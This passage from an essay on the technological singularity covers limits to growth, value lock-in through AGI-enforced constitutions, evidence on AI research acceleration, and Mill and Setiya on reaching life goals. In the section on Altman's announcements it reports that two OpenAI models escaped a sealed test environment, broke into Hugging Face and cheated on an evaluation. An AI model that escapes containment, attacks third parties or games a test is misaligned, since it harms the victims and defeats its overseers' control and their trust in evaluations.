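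To show how strange that would be, he asks readers to imagine the best second of their lives and to suppose, implausibly, that it was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. A year of such seconds would be worth about 3 × 10^8 world economies. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a year like that, the total would be about 3 × 10^78, which 2% growth would reach in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times better.

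As Karnofsky says, this isn't a proof. It also assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever makes output valuable, which economists' figures don't measure. But his positive argument is fairly convincing. Anyone who understood value well enough to pack that much of it into an atom would probably rearrange the galaxy as soon as they could, rather than improve it by 2% a year for ten thousand years.

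However, the argument is only about quantity. People can keep making new things without increasing how much they make, as a pianist can keep playing new music on the same piano for fifty years. Novelty is also finite. Bostrom points out that any closed system with finitely many states must eventually get stuck or repeat itself, like Vinge's tape loop. But a kilogram of matter holding 10^43 bits could be in 2^(10^43) different states, which is vastly more than 10^70. No civilisation would get through more than a minute fraction of these possibilities, so growth could stop very early in the history of art.

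### Whether problems run out

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea of a final state of knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that problems are soluble but inevitable. People make progress by finding good explanations, and each new explanation raises questions that nobody could have asked before. Biologists couldn't wonder how cells copy DNA until they knew that DNA carried genes. Deutsch holds that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow with the right knowledge, and that they will always be near the beginning, however much they learn.

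He and Bostrom both think that physical law ultimately limits technology, but they differ over whether civilisation will get close to that limit. Sandberg suggests that the stock of useful facts is finite, which is one reason to think civilisation might get close.

Deutsch has a good reply to part of this, which is that the laws of nature might fit on a page and still have consequences that are infinite for practical purposes. The rules of chess also fit on a page, yet they allow far more possible games than there are atoms in the galaxy. In mathematics, the supply of things to discover is strictly infinite, because Gödel proved that no consistent, mechanically listable set of axioms can settle every question about whole numbers. So physicists could complete their list of fundamental laws and still have almost everything else left to discover.

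But Sandberg's suggestion was about *useful* facts, and solving an endless supply of problems need not make technology endlessly better. Suppose each major discovery improves the efficiency of engines by half as much as the one before. If the first adds 10 percentage points, the second adds 5, the third adds 2.5, and even infinitely many discoveries would add only 20. Engineers would never run out of problems, but all the discoveries after the tenth would together add less than 0.02 percentage points. Thermodynamics does set a maximum efficiency for real engines.

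Deutsch can therefore be right that inquiry has no natural end even if Bostrom is right that capability does. Deutsch might answer that the most important discoveries change what people want, so that a measure such as efficiency stops mattering. For example, someone in 1800 who expected progress to mean better candles would not have thought of radio. Yet radio also turned out to have physical limits, and so would whatever came after it. A discovery that changed the known laws of physics would be a stronger challenge. If light speed turned out not to be a limit, most of the arithmetic above would fail. Nobody can rule out such a discovery, but it isn't a sound basis for planning.

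Physical limits might also end inquiry before the questions run out. Krauss and Starkman argue that an accelerating universe permits only a finite number of thoughts, which would be too few to work through an infinite list of problems.

### Capability, institutions and values can stop separately

People who talk about an end-state often don't distinguish between what a civilisation can do, how it organises itself and what it cares about. Any of these can stop changing while the others keep changing.

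Dickerson's history of farming offers a good example of a partial plateau in technology. After people had domesticated their first range of plants and animals, they added few new species for thousands of years, and most later improvements were better ways of using animals to turn the soil. Measured by the domestication of new species, progress had largely stopped. Dickerson writes that as late as 1700 most people lived in a way that would not have seemed strange to an early farmer. But people also invented writing and metalworking during those millennia, and history continued, with empires, new religions and many wars.

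The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the opposite case in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), arguing that liberal democracy was the final form of government. Bostrom observes that this could be true even if the beings who lived under it stopped being human. Fukuyama later worried that technology could undo his conclusion, because altering human nature might destroy the foundations of liberal democracy. Continued technological progress would then cause institutions to change again after they had reached their final form.

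Values are separate from both. A country can keep its constitution while its people change their minds about slavery, or keep its religion through several changes of government. A technologically mature civilisation could go on arguing about how to live, and still have elections, feuds and changes of fashion, even if nobody had invented anything important for a million years.

Technological maturity makes one kind of upheaval less likely, because there are no new inventions left to overturn the social order. But the technology needed to fix institutions or values in place might arrive long before maturity, in which case the most important end-state may have little to do with having discovered everything.

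### How values could become permanent

Writers call this possibility lock-in. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, uses the word for a feature of the world, "typically a negative element of human culture", that becomes stable for centuries or longer. The feature could also be good, such as a lasting ban on torture.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that AI could cause lock-in. They define lock-in as a feature of the world going from being quite uncertain in the long run to having far fewer likely outcomes. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values almost perfectly, and to build institutions that would pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

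Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, summarises how a dominant world power might do this with a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. It gives that AGI control of the police and the army, or makes every military and police robot obey its rulings.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
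4. It regularly reloads the original to check that the versions in use haven't drifted from their purpose. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

The third step is powerful. Suppose there are 21 copies, each with a 1% chance of becoming corrupt in any year, and the majority version overwrites the others every year. The constitution is lost only if at least 11 copies become corrupt in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is about 3 in 10^17 per year, or about 1 in 30,000 over a trillion years. No human institution is protected this well, because judges die and their successors interpret the same words differently.

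MacAskill describes other routes that depend on people instead of a constitution. Rulers might stop ageing or copy their own minds. If Stalin could have copied his mind, he could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. A government might also design its future citizens to approve of it, so it would not need to spy on them. Or people might edit their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs.

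The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as old scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If morality advances similarly, parents who could choose their children's values might end that progress, even in a free society and even if they meant well.

Settling space could also make an early division of power permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first may keep them indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small probes to every star in the galaxy at close to the speed of light, so the division might happen soon after an intelligence explosion.

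A government could stay in power indefinitely without securing power for ever at the outset. If it were fairly sure of ten years in power, it could use them to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on, which Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". After 27 rounds it would have ruled for more than a billion years. Even with a 5% risk of losing power in each round, it would have a one in four chance of lasting that long.

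The weak point in those figures is the assumption of a constant 5% risk per round. It requires the yearly risk to halve with each round, and the final round lasts for hundreds of millions of years. If the government instead faced a steady 0.1% risk each year, it would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. Lock-in therefore depends on the yearly risk continuing to fall, and it is an open question whether anything would make it fall.

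### Reasons to doubt it

The obvious objection is that no ruler or creed has ever stopped the world from changing. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves wildly until it drops into a slot. This comparison shows only that a long period of instability can end in a stable state. His better argument is that past instability had causes that technology might remove, such as rebellions, foreign rivals, surprising inventions and the deaths of rulers. But removing one or two wouldn't be enough, because any that remained would keep the yearly risk of change from falling very far.

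My 21 copies are also less safe than they seem, because the calculation assumes that they fail independently. Every copy would contain any mistake that the designers made at the start, and reloading the original would restore it. The first step of the recipe could also fail if the AGI's makers didn't give it the goals they intended. Lock-in might still happen then, but the civilisation could be stuck with values that nobody chose.

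It is also unclear how well fixed values would cope with new situations. The framers of the United States Constitution did not have to decide whether a copied mind gets one vote or two. A faithful AGI might give the answer it thought they would have given, but several answers could be equally faithful. MacAskill partly accepts this and prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning that events now affect the very long run without necessarily fixing its details. He thinks the American founders may already have achieved it, if liberal values survive in recognisable form and later shape institutions that AGI enforces.

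That claim is weaker than strict lock-in and much easier to believe. MacAskill thinks that events this century will probably settle about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, over how good the long-run future will be, though this fraction is a judgement and doesn't come from a model. Karnofsky also argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and lists the idea among the weakest parts of his series on why this century matters.

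Indefinite lock-in seems possible with advanced AI, but the argument that it is likely depends on many safeguards all holding at once. The physical limits on growth depend on far fewer conditions, because they apply whether or not anyone plans for them.

Lock-in could also stop technology well short of those limits. A government that wanted to stay in power for a million years would have good reason to fear inventions, and might ban research while rivals' ideas could still threaten it. People living under that government might find it hard to tell whether invention had stopped because there was nothing left to discover or because research was banned.

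## How anyone could tell that a singularity had arrived

Whether the singularity has arrived should have a definite answer if it is a state, but may not if it is a trend, because an exponential curve has no special moment. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that the singularity had arrived or was very near, so there are now claims to test.

### Signs to look for

Most of the notions of a singularity imply something that observers could check:

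| Notion | Sign of arrival | How soon anyone could know |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Doubling times keep getting shorter | After several doublings |
| Prediction horizon | Forecasts that used to beat guesswork no longer do | After enough forecasts have come due |
| Intelligence explosion | AI keeps improving AI when people stop contributing | Soon after people step back |
| Phase transition | People and their institutions no longer settle how society runs | Perhaps decades later |
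| Inflexion point or plateau | Yearly progress falls and doesn't recover | Only once the slowdown has lasted |

The table has no row for steady exponential growth because its doubling time would never change. The first row requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. If it shrinks once and then holds steady, the result is one of Hanson's steps.

The signs don't have to appear together. Machines might do all AI research in a country that still holds ordinary elections, and forecasts might fail because of a war. The first and last signs exclude each other, because progress can't speed up and level off at the same time. An announcement that the singularity has arrived is therefore not very informative unless the speaker explains which sign they mean.

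### What Altman and Musk announced

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing returns, but most of the post describes a gradual process with no such boundary. AI was helping researchers to build better AI, which Altman called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished from an AI updating its own code with complete autonomy. He wrote that the singularity would happen "bit by bit", along "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kelly had said almost the same about exponential curves, but concluded that the singularity never comes.

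Thirteen months later Altman was more definite. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast. "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Fortune, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. ABC News took him to mean that AI could now improve itself (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Altman also said he was thinking about "the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade, which suggests he thought something had been reached.

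Then, in a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". This contradicts his July statement that it was already in the singularity, so he was either speaking loosely or using the word for two different things. The rest of the interview, as reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), suggests a future event. Altman described full recursive self-improvement ("full RSI") as a button that people might push. He also wanted limits on how far AI outstrips people, so that they could still "make good predictions about the future". By his own account, then, neither the intelligence explosion nor the prediction horizon had arrived.

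Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in July. On 22 November he wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026) reposts a news item containing those words, and according to Walla's Israeli report *הסופר-אינטליגנציה כבר כאן*, he also declared that superintelligence was here. The reposted item reports that he also used "Welcome to the Singularity" for a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's self-driving software, but such an improvement is not a sign of a singularity in any of the five senses.

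His better evidence was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released the proof two days earlier. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that Alpöge developed it with the company's AI, Claude, over about six weeks. EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test* (2026) reports that such a proof would meet Musk's definition of superintelligence. The article still calls the problem unresolved, though Lean's maintainers had certified the proof on 21 November.

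Musk's definition is much easier to meet than Good's, which covers every intellectual activity. On the day Alpöge released the proof, the AI evaluation group METR published results that fall well short of Good's definition. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote on the same Sunday as Musk that superintelligence was arriving soon, but didn't say that it had arrived.

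Others rejected the July announcements. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said that none of the executives had defined the term and that no singularity would happen this decade. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called such talk "made up". Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Fortune that a singularity would require an AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

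Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, make two more technical objections. The first is that a language model can't change its own weights, the numbers set during training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. This is true of a single model, but an intelligence explosion only requires each model to build a better successor. Their more important point is that people still start every training run. They also deny that human and machine intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. This is a serious objection to Musk's inference of superintelligence from one proof, but a weaker one to worries about self-improvement, because an AI that was good only at AI research could still set off an explosion.

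### Whether progress is faster than exponential

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. The best models managed about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months means a doubling every 4.2 months, which is roughly consistent with that estimate, given that the tasks changed.

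METR's earlier estimate was seven months, so the doubling time has roughly halved. But *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, already had horizons growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. So far, the pace seems to have jumped once and then held for most of a year, whereas on a hyperbolic curve it would have kept rising. However, each estimate is a fit across many models and would be slow to pick up a recent change.

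Further acceleration should be visible fairly soon if it happens. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the first four would take just over a year and the fifth only 2.4 months. The formula would reach infinity after 36 months. METR's measurements are probably good enough to detect such a change. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed them to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reanalysis also couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time as well.

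Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that nobody can say AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which every unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, and that no such scale exists for capability. Hours are equal units of time, but a 20-hour task needn't demand twice the ability of a 10-hour one. If ability rises with the logarithm of task length, METR's exponential growth in task length is linear growth in ability. "Faster than exponential" therefore has a clear meaning for task lengths but not for intelligence.

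The same goes for the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point rise would normally take about four months. The record is above the trend, but one high score doesn't establish a new trend, and the index's points have no natural unit.

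AI revenue can be measured, and its growth rate has been rising. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. He notes that this could mislead because OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth does. Any sum of exponentials with different growth rates accelerates this way until the fastest-growing part dominates.

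### Whether AI improves AI without people

A direct test for an intelligence explosion would be to send an AI laboratory's researchers home for six months and see whether its models kept improving at the same rate. No company is known to have tried this, so the available evidence is indirect and concerns how much of the work people still do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These results imply a time horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's own research, compared with METR's figure of 27 hours on self-contained tasks.

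AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind by October 2026, but the lab found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

If AI instantly does a fraction p of the work and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p). With 12% of code changes made without human input, that factor is 1.14, which would be easy to miss. Automating half the work doubles the pace, automating 95% makes it 20 times faster, and automating 99% makes it 100 times faster. AI also speeds up the work people still do, so real gains can be larger. But most of the acceleration would come from removing the last few per cent of human work, so a modest speed-up today is weak evidence that a large one is far off.

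The largest measured effect comes from Anthropic. After examining the company for 11 weeks, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research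 by July.

A single doubling of the pace does not show that it will keep accelerating. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that is a forecast, not a measurement. Bostrom's view, quoted in The Week, seems about right. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but says today's systems lack continual learning, so working with one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

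"Recursive self-improvement" is becoming a looser term, though. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That need not contradict the October finding, since newer models may have benefited more. But he was using the term for AI that helps to build its successors, which doesn't imply that people have become unnecessary. Engineers who design new computer chips on old computers have had recursive self-improvement in that sense for decades.

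### Forecasts, institutions and plateaus

Forecasters disagree about whether AI is ahead of schedule. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, describes a path to superintelligence in detail. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario. Less than two weeks later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the scenario with the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. Naam found that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times too long, and that estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times too long.

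One of them looked at the speed of research and the other at the length of everyday tasks, so both could be right. For the prediction horizon, it matters that they could grade the forecast at all. If we had reached Vinge's wall, trend lines would predict no better than guesses, but METR's trend has held up so far. An over-optimistic forecast isn't a sign of the wall either. Vinge meant that we can't foresee a future shaped by greater minds, whereas Naam found that AI currently does less than expected. The Riemann proof was a surprise, but forecasters were often surprised before AI existed.

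These measurements provide little evidence about a new form of social organisation. VentureBeat wrote in November that "human researchers still set the agenda", yet "the threshold has clearly been crossed". That threshold can only be one in the speed of discovery, since by VentureBeat's own account people still decide what to discover. Marcus points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire them. This is mild evidence against a transformation of work, but a change in who runs society would show up in law, property and government, which benchmarks don't measure.

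A plateau is the easiest sign to rule out for now, because all the evidence of fast progress counts against it. Scores also level off when a test becomes too easy, which is easily mistaken for a plateau in ability. OpenAI's completion rate can't rise above 100%, however good its agents become, and METR has had to add longer tasks to keep its measure useful.

### A change with no first day

Even if people agreed that only the intelligence explosion counted, they couldn't name the day it began if human researchers contributed slightly less every week. The same problem arises in the puzzle of the heap, where removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, think that there is one grain whose removal ends the heap, but that nobody can know which it is. Others think that there is no fact of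 the matter in borderline cases.

A gradual singularity could be a real state, with a real "after", even if its arrival had no exact date. In the same way, people can tell midnight from noon even though night has no first moment of darkness.

The missing date matters mainly if the transition is slow. One observer might set the threshold at AI that succeeds half the time on a month's work (about 167 hours), and another at a year's work (about 2,000 hours). If METR's current trend continues from 27 hours, AI would reach the first threshold around September 2027 and the second around October 2028, so the observers would disagree for 13 months about whether the singularity had arrived. At the old doubling time of seven months, they would have disagreed for more than two years. If horizons doubled every day, they would disagree for less than four days. This fits Vinge's remark that a soft takeoff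 might leave its beginning and end open to debate.

Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. Much of the disagreement over whether it has arrived comes from different uses of the word rather than from borderline cases. Musk and Marcus mean different things by it, so they could have perfect information about every AI system in the world and still disagree. The remedy for this kind of disagreement is to define the word.

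### Seeing a transition from inside

Kelly argues on The Technium that the problem is deeper than definitions, because people inside a transition can't perceive it without concepts that only the next stage provides. He imagines a caveman at a fire suddenly announcing that they are all talking, while the others have no idea what he means. Kelly says this could never have happened, because language seemed continuous to the people acquiring it. Esther Dyson, an investor and writer, told him that such a transition is like waking up, which a person understands only afterwards.

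The example of language is persuasive partly because the change presumably took many generations, so nobody lived through enough of it to compare before and after. If a change happens within a few years, people can remember what came before. The Industrial Revolution was slower, and some observers misjudged it, but others noticed it while it was happening. Malthus and Ricardo, writing during its early decades, expected the limits of land to constrain growth, but by 1837 the French economist Adolphe Blanqui was already calling it an industrial revolution. Someone monitoring a sleeper through electrodes on the scalp can also see waking as it happens.

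Measured rates serve the same purpose for AI, since an observer can see that a doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6 months without having the concepts of a posthuman era. Kelly partly anticipates this reply. He says that things will speed up, but that the speed will hide the real change, "which is a change in the rules of the game". He has a point about the phase transition, because measurements cover only what somebody thought to count. An observer who judged England in the 1780s by its harvests would have missed the steam engine. But the objection doesn't apply to the other signs, which are defined by rates, forecasts and the amount of work people do.

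Measuring also takes time. OpenAI published its October figures in mid-November, and METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks. If Vinge's hard takeoff took less than 100 hours, it would end before anyone had published measurements of it.

In remarks that The Week reprints, Bostrom compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where someone can glide across the event horizon while "everything still seems the same as before". Physicists define an event horizon by whether light from a place can ever escape. That depends on everything that happens later, so no measurement on the spot can reveal one. Altman's June 2025 claim that humanity has passed the event horizon is therefore harder to verify than Bostrom's comparison suggests, because it means that humanity can no longer turn back. Marcus replies that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off", and OpenAI did shut down the models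 that attacked Hugging Face. Stopping every laboratory in every country would be much harder, and nobody has tested whether people could do it.

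## What happens when a goal has been achieved

If everyone agreed that the singularity had arrived, people who had only forecast it could move on to other forecasts. But those who had worked towards it, after years of asking what the future would bring, would have to ask what to do now that it was here. Nobody has yet faced this question after a singularity, but many people and organisations have reached, or at least imagined reaching, a goal they had organised their work around.

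### Mill imagines success

The best-known case is the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who never reached his goal. According to his *Autobiography*, Mill wanted to be "a reformer of the world" from 1821, when he first read Jeremy Bentham, and his idea of his own happiness depended entirely on this. He congratulated himself on the choice because he thought such a large and distant goal would always leave room for progress and "could never be exhausted by complete attainment".

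In the autumn of 1826, when John Stuart Mill was 20 and already in low spirits, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for could happen that instant. He couldn't help answering "No!" He had expected to find all his happiness in pursuing these reforms, and now that they had lost their appeal, he couldn't see why working toward them should interest him.

Mill went on working through the winter out of habit. After some months, he read a scene in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel in which a boy promises to take his dead father's place in the family. It moved him to tears, and he began to recover. In 1828 he read Wordsworth and found a pleasure that had "no connexion with struggle or imperfection", so it would remain even if reformers removed every great evil in the world.

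Mill suspected that the flaw in his life was "a flaw in life itself", and that pleasures might fade once nobody had to struggle for them. He also worried that composers would run out of tunes. This second worry was unfounded. Choosing each note from the 12 in the modern scale gives about 1.8 × 10^17 possible 16-note tunes, even without varying the rhythm. If only one in a billion were beautiful, there would still be about 185 million beautiful tunes.

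Mill offered more than one explanation for the crisis. His teachers had trained him to associate pleasure with the general good, and he thought his habit of analysing everything had worn the association away. He also concluded that people find happiness only when they aim at something else. In *The Midlife Crisis*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya (2014) finds the second explanation bizarre, since Mill had already been aiming at something other than his own happiness. Setiya sets the first aside because few people owe their desires to an education like Mill's.

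### Activities that finish and activities that don't

Setiya's own diagnosis starts from a difficult passage in Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, which distinguishes processes that are incomplete while they last from activities that are complete at every moment. Someone who is learning something has not yet learned it, but someone who is seeing has already seen, and someone who is living well has already lived well.

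Setiya builds on this with two terms from linguistics. Walking home is "telic", or completable, because it is over when the walker gets home. Going for a walk is "atelic", or open-ended, because the walker will eventually stop but no point on the route counts as having finished. In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, he says that nobody could "complete the project of hanging out with your friends". Both kinds of activity often occur in the same part of life. For example, he lists starting a family as completable and parenting as open-ended.

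Setiya draws on Arthur Schopenhauer to argue that completable goals disappoint. Schopenhauer held that people suffer when they lack what they want and are bored when they have everything they want, so life swings like a pendulum between pain and boredom. Setiya thinks this is much too gloomy. Wanting an answer needn't hurt, and a scientist halfway through a problem may be enjoying herself.

Setiya argues that someone who cares about a completable goal tries to complete it, and completing it removes it from their life. He compares this to making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye". In his view, having plenty of other goals doesn't help, because the person treats each of them the same way. Living for ever wouldn't help either, since it would only add more goals to the list.

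This explains Mill's mistake in thinking his goal was inexhaustible when it was only a long way off. Reformers could in principle bring about a just society, and they would then have no more reforming to do. Setiya would classify even an impossible task as aiming at an end state. For example, listing every prime number aims at a complete list, although nobody can ever finish it.

Setiya considers another explanation, also rooted in Aristotle, that Mill's work only removed bad things. Aristotle remarked that nobody chooses war for its own sake, and that a man who made enemies of his friends to have battles would seem a murderer. Similarly, it would be mad to preserve injustice to give reformers something to do. So a life needs something that would be worth doing even with no evils left to fight. Setiya agrees, but says this can't be the whole problem. He imagines a scientist who values discovery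 for its own sake. She answers one question, moves on to the next, and may still wonder what it all amounts to. If she found the final theory, she would have to ask what to do next.

### Whether success empties a life

Setiya recommends caring more about open-ended activities. He thinks a scientist should solve problems in order to do science, rather than do science only to solve problems. This is good advice for someone whose theorems matter mainly to herself, but it sounds wrong for someone developing a vaccine. A doctor who cured patients in order to practice medicine would have her priorities backwards, like Aristotle's warmonger.

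Setiya partly answers this objection by accepting that completable goals can be valuable in themselves and saying only that it is a mistake to let them dominate a life. He is tempted to add that in an ideal life they would be only means, though he admits to "much self-doubt" about this. The doubt seems justified, because the point of most completable goals is the result, which usually outlasts the work. People who finish building a house, for example, can live in it. Setiya replies to a similar objection that appreciating a finished achievement is itself an open-ended activity. That is true, but it also means that success can create open-ended activities as well as use up completable ones, so finishing things looks far less self-destructive.

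Mill's case is weaker evidence than it first appears. He was depressed before he asked his question, so the "No!" may have been a symptom, and in that mood he would probably have felt the same about any good news. He also recovered without giving up the goal. His life had changed to include poetry, countryside and conversation, but he went on campaigning for reform and, as a member of parliament in 1867, proposed giving women the vote.

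People are also poor judges of how success will feel. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found in 1998 that academics expected to be much happier for years if they won tenure than if they were turned down, but those who had won it in the previous five years were not noticeably happier than those who had failed. If success affects happiness so much less than people expect, a theory of life should not rely on how they imagine success will feel.

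After Apollo 11 reached the Moon, Buzz Aldrin became depressed and drank heavily. He wrote openly about having no goal left, although depression also ran in his family. His crewmate Neil Armstrong went on to teach engineering, and Michael Collins, the third member of the crew, ran the National Air and Space Museum. Three men are too few to prove much, but their lives suggest that the same success can affect people differently.

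Achieving a goal probably empties a life if nearly everything in that life served the goal. Most people also have friends, work and habits that never finish, so for them success is more likely to leave a gap. Setiya argues for a deeper problem that would trouble people however many goals they had, but his case rests on a feeling that some readers will recognise and others won't. He says his project isn't empirical.

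### Which futurist goals can be finished

Futurists' stated goals differ in the same way:

| Goal | Type | When the work would be over |
|---|---|---|
| Cure ageing | Completable | When treatment stops people's bodies from declining with age |
| Build general AI | Completable | When a machine can do roughly any mental work a person can |
| End scarcity | Completable | When everyone has plenty of what they need |
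| Understand more | Open-ended | Never |
| Explore | Open-ended | Never, unless explorers run out of places they can reach |
| Grow | Open-ended | Never by its own definition, though physics sets limits |
| Keep civilisation safe | Needs permanent upkeep | Never, because past safety doesn't prevent the next disaster |

Keeping civilisation safe, the goal in the last row, does not fit comfortably into either of Setiya's types. Like going for a walk, it has no finishing point, but nobody does it for the pleasure of doing it. A single failure could also end it permanently, so the closest everyday comparison is staying healthy.

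Completable goals tend to need upkeep once achieved. A cure for ageing would probably mean repeated treatments, and the end of scarcity would last only as long as people or machines kept producing things. A small change of wording can also determine whether a goal is completable. "Explore space" can go on indefinitely, whereas "visit every star in the galaxy" is an enormous task that could eventually be finished.

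In *The Singularity is Near! What's Next?*, Olson (2011) argues that people who expect a singularity, unlike the followers of every other major worldview, have no destination in mind. Religions offer heaven or nirvana, while transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond their present limits, prefer to see humanity as a process without an endpoint. This is true of some transhumanists, but not of Kurzweil, whose sixth epoch is clearly a destination, or of anyone whose main aim is to defeat ageing.

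Olson then asks how people would decide what was worth doing once technology let them do almost anything. She suggests that direction could come from three sources. People would inherit values from their history, a point she takes from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. They would also have new threats to survive. Finally, the physical world would influence where they went, as rivers once did for settlers. Her example is a network of paths through the solar system along which a spacecraft needs very little fuel.

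The need to survive is the strongest of these because it can't be met once and for all. Inherited values would also help if at least some of them could never be fully achieved. The fuel-saving paths are less convincing. They reduce the fuel needed for a journey but give no reason to make it, and a civilisation with energy to spare could ignore them.

### What organisations do when they succeed

An organisation's staff, donors and habits may all outlast its purpose. Sociologists have studied what happens then, and one of them, David Sills, reviews this work in his half of *Voluntary Associations*, an encyclopedia article whose other half is by the anthropologist Michael Banton.

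Sills distinguishes goal displacement from goal succession. In goal displacement, members come to treat the procedures as the purpose, or leaders concentrate on keeping their positions. Union officials, for instance, may be reluctant to give up their status and go back to the workbench. In goal succession, the organisation takes up a new goal after it reaches the old one or events make the old one irrelevant. The sociologist Peter Blau, who named this process in 1955 after studying two government agencies, wrote that reaching objectives "generates a strain toward finding new objectives". An organisation needs new objectives to motivate its members and justify its existence.

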